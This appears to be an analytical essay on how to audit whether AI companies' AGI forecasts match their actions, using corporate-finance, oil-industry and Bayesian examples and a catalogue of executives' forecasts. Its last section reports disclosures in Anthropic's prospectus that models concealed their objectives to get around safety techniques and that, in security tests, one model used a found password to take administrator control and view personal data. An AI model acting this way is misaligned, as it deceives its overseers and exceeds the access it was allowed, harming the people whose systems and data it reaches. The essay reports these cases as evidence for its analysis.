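| One company: earnings forecast and planned investment | 0.31 | 60% |
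| One company: earnings forecast and actual spending | 0.21 | 57% |
| One investor: return forecast and share in stocks | 0.16 | 55% |

For a single company or investor, the action identifies the more optimistic forecast only slightly better than a coin toss would. These people were presumably sincere, so a single decision that doesn't fit an executive's forecast is quite ordinary.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI companies, though. The finance chiefs were forecasting ordinary earnings, and half of their forecasts were for growth between 2 and 15 percent. People who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2028 are disagreeing about whether a change on the scale of the industrial revolution is imminent. Such a large difference in belief should affect behavior more. If two forecasts at the same company were three standard deviations apart, the more optimistic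 one would go with the larger planned investment about 75 percent of the time. That is much better than 60 percent, but we would still be wrong a quarter of the time if we inferred beliefs from one decision.

### Reading beliefs from stock options

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) inferred what chief executives believed from what the executives did with their own money. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on respondents telling the truth. The data cover 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

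Companies often pay chief executives in options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Chief executives' salaries, reputations and savings already depend on the company, so a cautious executive should exercise the options and sell the shares once the price has risen enough. One who keeps holding the options presumably expects the price to rise further. In one of their measures, Malmendier and Tate labeled chief executives overconfident if they ever kept an option until its last year, typically the tenth. Of 661 chief executives, 85 did. By then, the share price was typically far above the option's fixed price, with a median gap of 253 percent.

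There are other reasons to hold an option, and Malmendier and Tate checked several of them:

- **Inside information.** Executives who knew good news was coming should have earned more by waiting. But those who held profitable options past a calculated threshold beat the S&P 500 stock index only 46 percent of the time.
- **Inertia.** More than 68 percent of those who held an option to its last year had made other trades in their company's stock or options during the previous two years.
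- **Taste for risk.** This might explain keeping options, but it would not easily explain why some chief executives also kept buying more of their company's shares.

Malmendier and Tate then tested the inferred belief against a different kind of decision. Overconfident chief executives think the market undervalues their company, so they dislike raising money by selling shares and should invest more when the company has cash. Under a version of the measure based on holding very profitable options past their fifth year, overconfident chief executives invested about 23 cents more of each extra dollar of cash flow than the others did.

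*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) later checked the measure against four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had conducted, mostly before the candidates became chief executives. Those who went on to hold their options to the last year had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, which fits what psychologists report about overconfident people. But only nine of the 67 chief executives in the sample held options that long, and the interviewers had not rated overconfidence itself. The paper also notes that some boards forbid executives to sell.

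The method could be applied to AI companies, but it would not be enough to establish whether executives expect transformative AI. An AI executive who refuses to sell any shares probably thinks the company is undervalued, but the reason could be an expectation of AGI in 2028 or of strong coding software sales in 2027.

### Oil companies' pledges and spending

Finance chiefs and investors, whom nobody accuses of hypocrisy, give us a baseline for judging oil companies, which do face that accusation. In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) examined documents from 2009 to 2020. They counted 39 climate and energy keywords in annual reports, scored the companies on 25 questions about pledges and actions, and collected figures on production and investment.

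The language changed greatly, especially at the European companies. Shell used "renewable" 3 times in its 2009 report and 91 times in its 2020 report. BP's use of words about transition rose from 50 to 418. The companies' actions lagged behind their language. In 2019 BP pledged to increase its business outside oil and gas, but that same year it added 58,000 square kilometers to the area where it could explore for them. Li and colleagues concluded that accusations of "greenwashing", or overstating environmental performance, appear well-founded.

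The study's scoring has two weaknesses that matter to anyone who might copy it to audit AI companies. Each question earned a company +1 for a supporting pledge or action, −1 for a contradicting one, and 0 if the documents contained no evidence. Because 14 questions covered pledges and disclosure and only 11 covered actions, pledges would have the higher total even at a company that did everything it promised. Five of the 11 action questions also gave credit for having written a concrete strategy, which is closer to a pledge than to an action. The shortage of action is more striking given such generous scoring.

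The size of a shortfall can also depend on which end of a pledged range is used. Shell pledged to spend $1 billion to $2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, which was $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues describe this as less than half of what Shell pledged, which is true of the top of the range, but it is 10 percent below the bottom.

A more basic problem with consistency audits is that a company can do well by having modest beliefs, or by keeping quiet about ambitious ones. ExxonMobil argued that if one company cut production, the production would move to another, and it made no climate-related cuts. Its score for actions never rose above zero, yet its words and deeds on production matched better than BP's because it had promised so little.

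Another check is whether a company's accounts contradict its public forecasts. Suppose an oil field holds 100 million barrels that cost $40 each to produce. Before discounting, the field is worth $3 billion if the company assumes a price of $70 a barrel, but only $1 billion if it assumes $50. A company that publicly expects the world to abandon oil but values its fields at $70 a barrel has two different forecasts. In *Flying Blind* (2021), the think tank Carbon Tracker and the Climate Accounting Project reviewed the 2020 accounts of 107 companies with high emissions. More than 70 percent gave no indication that they had considered climate matters in preparing those accounts. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, has since added a similar check to its company ratings.

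A company that doesn't mention climate in its accounts may have considered it and decided that it made no material difference, so the omission doesn't prove that the assumptions were wrong. Still, this method seems to transfer to AI companies better than keyword counts do, because companies must put numbers on their expectations in their accounts, such as how many years a chip will remain useful, and outside auditors examine those numbers.

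### What Exxon's scientists knew

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compares what the company said in public with what its scientists wrote, classifying 187 documents by their position on climate change. About 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the company's advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles, acknowledged this, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

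Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so some of this contrast is between Mobil's advertisements and Exxon's science. The explanation that people within a company believe different things also applies here, because scientists wrote the papers and other staff wrote the advertisements. But it is a weaker excuse when the scientists have told management what they found.

A follow-up study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023), compared the projections of the company's scientists with the warming that followed. Most were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of independent academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first become detectable. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact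 Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew decades* (2023), Supran said that the company had meanwhile exaggerated the uncertainties and criticized climate models in its public statements.

This case is strong because of the documents. ExxonMobil's investments alone could not have shown what it believed, because a company that cared only about profit might fully accept the science and still keep drilling.

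### Understating and overstating a belief

Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating a belief that helps their business, whereas they accuse oil companies of playing down one that hurt theirs. An Exxon memo that accepted global warming was strong evidence of belief because the conclusion was so inconvenient for the company. An internal memo at an AI company predicting AGI by 2028 is weaker evidence, since managers may use the same prediction to motivate staff or justify a budget. The equivalent of Exxon's memo would be one showing that the AI company's executives privately expected AGI in 2045.

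Companies have exaggerated about AI before. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Regulators call this "AI washing". One way to look for it is to compare a firm's claims about AI with whether it hires AI specialists or files AI patents. This comparison can be unfair to a firm that buys good AI from a supplier, because it may not need specialists or patents of its own.

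This test is too easy for the companies that build the most advanced models, because Anthropic and OpenAI would employ AI specialists no matter when they expected transformative AI to arrive.

The oil comparison may still apply directly to what AI companies say about risk. An AI company has a commercial reason to exaggerate how capable its systems will soon be, but it may also have a reason to play down how dangerous they are, especially to investors and regulators. Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's prospectus was that it played down the danger. So an auditor who obtained a company's internal forecasts should check them for both lower estimates of capability and higher estimates of risk than the company gives publicly.

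## How to carry out an audit step by step

Researchers have scored AI companies on their pledges, much as they have scored oil companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI companies did about the eight voluntary commitments the White House obtained from them in 2023. Although promises are easier to score than beliefs, the study is a good template for an audit.

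### Scoring promises to the White House

Sixteen companies had signed the eight commitments by July 2024, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. The commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) became three indicators: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

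The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Meta 67 and Apple 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average is 17 percent in the abstract but 23 percent in the results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data company whose score on this measure is 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the score table.

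Indicators that do not apply to a company can also inflate its score. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Anthropic gained four points from indicators that did not apply to it, and would have scored 77 percent without them.

Wang and colleagues say that much of the wording is too vague to score consistently. For instance, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would be enough. The researchers gave the point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the goal. Meta received it for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

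They describe their 76 percent agreement as substantial, but two scorers who each awarded the point about half the time would agree on half the items by chance, so 76 percent is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up during scoring. This makes the final scores more consistent but lets what the scorers already know about a company influence the test.

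If trained researchers disagree this often about promises, they will probably disagree more about beliefs, because no document lists what a belief requires. Auditors also have to compare each belief with a rival belief. A company can fairly get credit for keeping a promise that it would have kept anyway, but an action that it would have taken under either belief is no evidence of which one it holds. For example, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

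### The procedure

The steps below keep the White House study's fixed list of questions and two independent scorers. Much of the rest comes from *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), a guide to weighing rival explanations of a single political event.

1. Record each forecast with its speaker, date, audience, definition and probability.
2. Turn it into a distribution over arrival dates, and make a separate one for economic effects.
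3. Before looking at behavior, write down what the forecast predicts in each area, such as pay or computing contracts, and what a specific rival belief predicts.
4. Collect the behavior, noting when the company made each decision and how easily it could reverse it.
5. Have two coders separately give each item a likelihood ratio, as a range.
6. Discount items that share a cause.
7. Ask the company for its explanation, and test it.
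8. Publish the verdict together with what would change it.

### From a forecast to predictions

Suppose in January 2026 the chief executive of Larkfield, a fictional AI company, tells investors there is a 60 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The executive uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do any job a person does at a computer.

An auditor can easily record a forecast without the definition it relies on. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, readers discussed whether two of Dario Amodei's forecasts conflict. One was about AI that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and the other was about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One reader thought it reasonable to have different timelines for the two. An auditor who recorded both as "AGI" would have found a contradiction that may not exist.

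If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, as in the ten-year contract example, Larkfield's forecast implies about 20 percent a year. The chance of arrival is then 37 percent by the end of 2027, 68 percent by the end of 2030 and 90 percent by the end of 2035. If the auditor thinks a lag of one, three or five years between arrival and large economic effects is equally likely, the chance of those effects by the end of 2030 is 32 percent. The auditor should compare Larkfield's revenue plans with this lower figure and its research plans with the 68 percent.

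The rival belief has to be specific. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a suspect's glove found at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other candidate is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other candidate is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. "Not AGI by 2029" is too vague a rival because it covers both 2031 and never, and a company that expected AGI in 2031 would behave much like one that expected it in 2029. For Larkfield, the auditor chooses a rival belief with a median of 20 years to AGI and ordinary growth in software sales until then.

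The auditor then writes down, for each area, how likely a company would be to act a certain way under each belief. For pay, the auditor might put the chance that a company would make employees wait six years for their shares at 10% if it holds the forecast and 30% if it holds the rival belief. Anyone who thinks these estimates are wrong can object before knowing which numbers would help Larkfield.

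### Weighing what the company did

Fairfield and Charman recommend expressing likelihood ratios in decibels, as engineers do with sound:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A tenfold ratio is 10 decibels, and a twofold ratio is about 3. The number is negative when the evidence favors the rival belief. The auditor can then add the decibel values of separate items instead of multiplying their ratios. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people cannot reliably judge differences smaller than about one decibel, so coders gain little by arguing over them.

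In the table below, each range covers both coders' estimates for Larkfield.

| Decision in 2026 | Can Larkfield reverse it? | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: ten-year plan assumes revenue growth of 12% a year | Easily | −7 to −3 | −5 |
| June: new employees' shares vest over six years | For future hires | −7 to −3 | −5 |
| June: five-year training program for junior accountants | At some cost | −7 to −3 | −5 |
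| September: gives up a $400 million contract for a product due in 2033, to free engineers for AI research | No | +4 to +8 | +6 |
| October: buys more AI chips | By reselling them | 0 to +1 | +0.5 |

These estimates depend partly on how easily the company could reverse a decision. Permanently giving up the contract is fairly strong evidence of belief, like the cancelled project discussed earlier. A plan that the finance staff could rewrite in an afternoon is weaker evidence, although it is more likely to be up to date.

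Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, a thousandfold ratio, as decisive, and nothing at Larkfield comes close. They also warn that any such numbers are partly arbitrary. Other political scientists have doubted whether the method is worth the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends it. For an audit, the method's main advantage is probably that two people who disagree can find the item they disagree about.

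### Items that share a cause

The middle values in the table add up to −8.5 decibels. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that Larkfield believes its forecast would lower that to 12 percent.

But suppose the finance chief made all three June decisions in one planning round, using a template from a previous employer. Adding them as if they were independent counts the template three times. If N items are equally informative and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, they are worth only this many independent items:

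N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

This correction comes from Joseph Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), which derived it for combining experts' forecasts. Here ρ is the correlation between decisions among companies that hold the same belief. With ρ = 0.7, the three June decisions count as 3 / 2.4 = 1.25 independent ones. Their total shrinks from −15 to −6.25 decibels, which brings the total for all five items to +0.25. The observer ends with a probability of 51 percent instead of 12 percent.

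The correlation is a judgment, so the auditor should try several values. The June decisions alone would lower the observer's probability from 50 percent to 3 percent if they were independent, to 13 percent with a correlation of 0.4, and to 24 percent if they were duplicates. Even a moderate correlation removes most of the overstatement.

Collecting more items of the same kind hardly helps, because items with correlation ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent items. With a correlation of 0.7, a hundred cautious decisions from the same template would be worth less than one and a half independent decisions. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such ceilings tend to be "remarkably low".

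If the auditor knows the shared cause, it is better to estimate how likely each decision was given the decisions already counted, as Fairfield and Charman advise. Once we know that Larkfield used the template for its revenue plan, we would expect it to use the template's vesting schedule and training program too, whatever it believed, so those two decisions add little evidence of its beliefs.

Wrongly assuming that events are independent has caused serious harm. At the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two babies, a medical expert squared the estimated frequency of one cot death in a family like hers and got 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society (2002) called the calculation invalid because it would hold only if cot deaths arose independently within families. The mathematics magazine Plus put the figure at around 1 in 130,000, using 1 in 1,303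 for a first death and about 1 in 100 for a second. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would have given 1 in 1.7 million, so assuming independence accounts for a 13-fold error. The rest comes from the expert's lower starting rate. A court overturned Clark's conviction in 2003.

The same correction applies to the coders. A panel of AI models used in place of two people may provide far fewer independent judgments than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families made many of the same mistakes when judging whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

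AI is more useful for finding documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI developers, used AI agents to search for company disclosures, but people reviewed everything the agents found.

### The company's explanation and the verdict

Asking companies for information can change the evidence a great deal. When the transparency index began requesting reports from companies in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. An auditor should therefore publish the results from before and after the company's reply, so readers can see how much the reply changed them.

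Some companies will not answer an auditor's questions. The Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to each of the nine AI companies graded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and five replied. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began.

Suppose Larkfield replies that its lender insisted on the cautious revenue plan. In such cases, Fairfield and Charman advise assessing the fact that the source made the claim, without assuming the claim is true. Larkfield would probably say this whatever it believed, so the reply alone provides about zero decibels of evidence. The loan agreement would be much better evidence. If it shows that the lender capped the growth forecast at 12 percent, the auditor removes the revenue plan from the calculation.

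This changes the result surprisingly little. The two remaining June decisions contribute −5.9 decibels, and the observer's probability rises from 51 to 54 percent. Without the correction for shared causes, it would have risen from 12 to 31 percent.

The coders' ranges matter more. Before Larkfield's reply, using the lowest estimate for every item would have given 25 percent, and using the highest would have given 77 percent. The auditor should conclude that Larkfield's behavior does not show whether it believes the forecast. The auditor should also publish the overall likelihood ratio, about 1.15, so that readers can start from their own estimates. Someone who started out 80 percent confident would move to 82 percent.

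The auditor should then name events that would change the verdict. If Larkfield gives up another contract like the one it dropped in September, for unrelated reasons, the probability rises from 54 to 82 percent. If a new finance chief discards the template and still chooses six-year vesting, it falls to about 27 percent. Writing this down in advance makes it harder for the auditor to explain away an inconvenient event.

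### How audits go wrong

An auditor who chooses items after seeing them can reach almost any verdict. Suppose Larkfield had made 12 independent decisions, six worth +3 decibels and six worth −3. Together they would be no evidence either way, but a critic who reported only the six that looked bad would move an observer from 50 percent to below 2 percent. The critic might do this unintentionally, because mismatches are more memorable than matches. The White House study avoided this by scoring every company on every indicator. An auditor should likewise list the areas where a search found nothing.

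Old decisions can also mislead an auditor. If Larkfield signed a 15-year lease in 2021, the lease doesn't show whether the company is acting on a forecast its chief executive made in 2026. But if the lease allowed the company to leave in 2026 and it chose to stay, the audit should include that choice, dated 2026.

Auditors also tend to treat a chief executive's words as the firm's belief. At Larkfield, the finance chief made the three cautious decisions. If the chief executive personally gave up the contract, 54 percent may be a poor summary of a company whose two most senior people disagree. Auditors would do better to check each executive's forecast against the decisions that person controls.

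Finally, some tests are impossible to pass. A critic might say that a company that buys many chips is merely greedy, and that one that buys few doesn't believe its own forecast. This violates the rules of probability, because if an action is evidence against a belief, not taking it must be evidence for the belief. Signing the office lease in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, or 0.75, so declining to sign has a ratio of 0.4 to 0.2, or 2. A critic who counts signing the lease as evidence against the company's belief must therefore count declining it as even stronger evidence for the belief.

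Before collecting any evidence, an auditor can check that the audit could reach either verdict by inventing one company that would clearly pass and another that would clearly fail. It can be hard for a reader to check this in a published audit. For example, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less about safety than their rhetoric suggests. It published its evidence, but its seven reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so a reader cannot work out what conduct would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

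## What company leaders have said, and to whom

An audit begins with a record of forecasts, and the six companies differ widely in how much they have said. Anthropic's chief executive has given probabilities, while Microsoft's has dismissed the idea of announcing AGI.

### The forecasts

Dario Amodei gave his fullest forecast in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as a person does. He was 90 percent confident that this would arrive within ten years. He was unsure partly because of possible events such as an invasion of Taiwan, and partly because success is hard to verify in some tasks, such as writing a novel. He also had a "hunch", at about 50/50, that it would take one to two years,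 or perhaps up to three.

Amodei separately estimated the delay between the geniuses existing and trillions of dollars in revenue. He said it might be one or two years and could be as long as five, though he doubted it would take that long.

Anthropic had earlier forecast slightly sooner dates. In March 2025 it gave the White House a window of late 2026 or early 2027, and Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, gave the same window in an interview, *5 questions for jack clark* (2025). That window centers on about January 2027, and Amodei's one-to-two-year hunch centers on August 2027, so the expected date moved seven months later over eleven months. Amodei told Patel that he had originally predicted 2026, "maybe 2027", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the essay, however, he wrote only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. An auditor should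 use the original wording of a forecast, because even the person who made it may remember it as firmer than it was.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has moved the other way, toward earlier dates. He long said AGI was at least five to ten years off, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. In May 2026 he still broadly expected it around 2030, with 2029 a possibility, as reported in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. At Stanford's business school in June he said it was three to five years away, give or take one, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports both estimates. The midpoint of his range fell by 18 months between June and October, but four of those months were just time passing, so the date at the midpoint moved 14 months earlier, from June 2030 to April 2029.

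The earlier part of this history is less certain. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that other outlets reported longer timelines for AGI from Hassabis's appearances at Davos and at an Indian summit in February.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, forecasts an easier milestone he calls Minimal AGI, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. Legg's forecast is unusually good evidence of sincerity because he was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028 on his blog in 2011, when DeepMind was a tiny start-up and the date had little commercial use.

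OpenAI's leaders have become harder to hold to a date for AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the company knew how to build AGI and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. By early September 2026 he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Within days OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

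Elon Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any one person by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gave investors no date of his own for superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He said some people expect it in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta should build computing capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case.

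Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to judge by whether the world economy was growing by 10 percent a year, and he didn't say when that would happen. A year later Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would automate most professional tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months.

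| Speaker | Date | What arrives | Forecast | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Jan 2025 | Agents that "join the workforce" | Possibly in 2025 | Blog readers |
| Nadella | Feb 2025 | World growth of 10% a year | No date | Podcast |
| Clark | Mar 2025 | AI matching Nobel winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 | News interview |
| Zuckerberg | Oct 2025 | Superintelligence | Others' range: a few years to seven or more | Investors |
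| Musk | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | By the end of 2026 or 2027 | Davos |
| Amodei | Feb 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 50% in one to two years, maybe three; 90% in ten | Podcast |
| Suleyman | Feb 2026 | Automation of most computer-based professional tasks | 12 to 18 months | Newspaper |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | News interview |
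| Brockman | Sep 2026 | AGI, left vague | Arguably already here | Reporters |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Two to three years | Newspaper |
| Legg | Nov 2026 | AI with typical human mental abilities | 65% before 2028 | The public |

### How the definition moves the date

Seven weeks after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. The two could still agree completely about what current models can do, because Hassabis requires AGI to have every mental ability people have, including originality. In his proposed Einstein Test, a system trained only on what was known by 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 describes a different version, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target.

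Either version would be a flawed test, because a system might fail for lack of training text. Today's models learn from trillions of words, far more than survive from before 1911.

Brockman gave no test for whether AGI had been reached. Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, which is roughly what Altman had just called it. Brockman's claim that humanity has entered the AGI era is weak evidence of what he believes, since a company president launching a product would be tempted to make it whether or not he believed it. He repeated the claim in an interview with the investment firm a16z, according to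 IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026).

Different definitions of AGI can also explain why two people at one company give different dates. Legg thinks Minimal AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2027, and Hassabis expects full AGI in late 2028 or 2029. These forecasts are consistent if AI needs another year or two to gain the last human abilities. Google DeepMind has also described AGI as close, which fits either date. It did so in September 2026, when it set up an institute to study what follows AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

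A forecast can also come true without the consequences people expected. In 2026, Patel agreed that Amodei had correctly predicted three years earlier that AI would be able to pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. But Patel was unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could automate much of white-collar work.

Amodei said that existing methods were enough to produce trillions of dollars in revenue, even if AI never learned on the job as people do. So planning for trillions in revenue would not by itself show that Anthropic expected what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses."

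### Forecasts that have come due

Few of these forecasts have reached their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks eleven prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four it counted as wrong came from Musk, Altman and Amodei. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often company leaders are right.

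Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, which was then 20 months away. In January 2026 he gave a revised date that was 11 to 23 months away. We can infer little from a forecast that stays the same distance in the future about what the speaker expects in any particular year.

Whether Altman's forecast was wrong is more debatable. He wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and companies were already using them to write software that year. He also suggested that they would materially change what companies produce, which is harder to show. Because he wrote "may," the forecast could never be quite wrong, but readers should also have learned little from it.

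In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and he disputes that this forecast missed. He told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, and that people had misunderstood it as a forecast that 90 percent of software engineers would lose their jobs. He is right that these are very different claims, because an AI can write nearly every line while engineers still decide what to build, set up the systems and test the result. But the original forecast had no exception for companies slower than Anthropic, so it seems fair to call it a miss for the industry as a whole.

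The period Anthropic forecast, late 2026 or early 2027, has not yet ended. In June 2025 Clark told a US House committee that the company expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. If that means AI will already have changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, the forecast is about to fail. If it means AI capable of causing such a change, people will still disagree in January about whether the forecast came true.

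### What lawmakers heard

Clark gave Congress a date close to the one he gave the press, but he sounded less certain in his newsletter. In *Import AI 405*, published in March 2025, he wrote that powerful systems would "perhaps" arrive toward the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that he was worried about basing policy on short timelines (Clark, 2025).

Clark said everything he had advocated so far would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. His examples included outside testing organizations, better monitoring of the economy, and more chip factories and power plants. He also listed measures people would regret if the timelines proved wrong. Governments could require outside tests before a model's release, which would slow development. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made their staff miserable. People like Clark could dramatize particular dangers, but they would look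 foolish if nothing happened.

Clark described a dilemma without resolving it. Some critics quoted this list as an argument against regulation, but he also asked whether the safer measures would be enough if AI arrived by 2027, and answered "almost certainly not".

Clark is effectively saying here that an auditor cannot infer Anthropic's timeline from its policy work. If he chose proposals because they made sense whenever transformative AI arrived, a company with long timelines would have made them too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Support for one of the measures he called regrettable would be much better evidence.

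Hassabis told Axios that he used "a little bit provocative" terms, such as the "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists prepare. That is a reason to discount his imagery more than the dates he predicts. His message on regulation has varied. In May he welcomed signs that Washington might require testing before models are released, but in October he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The week before, according to Kanchwala, he had warned in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. Someone who favors tests and opposes most other rules could hold all these views, but he gave each audience a different emphasis.

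### What investors heard

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people "within our organization" share this concern. The warning gives no probability or timeframe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) cites it alongside Amodei's public estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. He also said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", The State of AI reported.

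Reporters and critics have judged the filing differently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, noting that it mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and treats controlling AI as a mostly routine problem. Mills seems to be comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, none of which warns about the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz seems to be comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

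The length of the risk section doesn't help much in deciding between them. Mills reports that it has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400, so much of the difference from Meta may reflect how lawyers now write these documents.

The filing is more specific about dangers short of extinction. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well their goals match its intentions. It also says the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Mills points to Anthropic's disclosure that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to take administrator control, then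 viewed someone's personal information.

### How far lawyers explain the difference

Before Anthropic's filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the law firm Wilson Sonsini would word the risk that its client might end civilization. The filing's cover lists Wilson Sonsini, a second law firm and four Anthropic representatives among those receiving copies, so several people might have softened the wording.

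Legal caution explains some of the pattern well. Lawyers would naturally include a break-in that has already happened, because investors could sue if Anthropic left it out. They would leave out one man's opinion that there is a 10 to 25 percent chance of human extinction, because nobody can verify it and a hostile regulator or plaintiff could quote it against the company.

But legal caution explains the mild tone less well. A lawyer worried only about lawsuits over understated risks would make the warning about extinction longer and blunter. Lawyers should also tone down ambitious claims about technology, yet Mowshowitz finds one at the center of the filing. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Amodei likewise told Patel in February that closing the loop was one of Anthropic's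 biggest priorities. If the filing states this ambition about as strongly as the interviews did but describes the danger more mildly, a wish to sell shares probably contributed to the difference.

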